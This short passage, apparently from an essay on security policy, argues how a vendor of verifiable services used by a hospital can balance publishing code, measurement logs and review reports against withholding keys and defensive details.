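Publishing code does not guarantee that a well-meaning reader will find a flaw before an attacker does. Volunteers overlooked the flaws behind one of the November 2026 attacks on verifiable services. A vendor that publishes its code should therefore also pay people to review it.

The hospital can accept different disclosure rules for different material. Measurements should enter the log before the software handles any data, since the client's check depends on them. The vendor can delay publishing a full review report until it has fixed the serious flaws. It can also hold back a software image while it waits for a supplier's fix, if the delay has a fixed limit and an outside reviewer has examined the change. The vendor can reasonably withhold secret keys and the details of its guards and alarms, but it has a weak case for withholding an old report if it says it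 has fixed every flaw in it.
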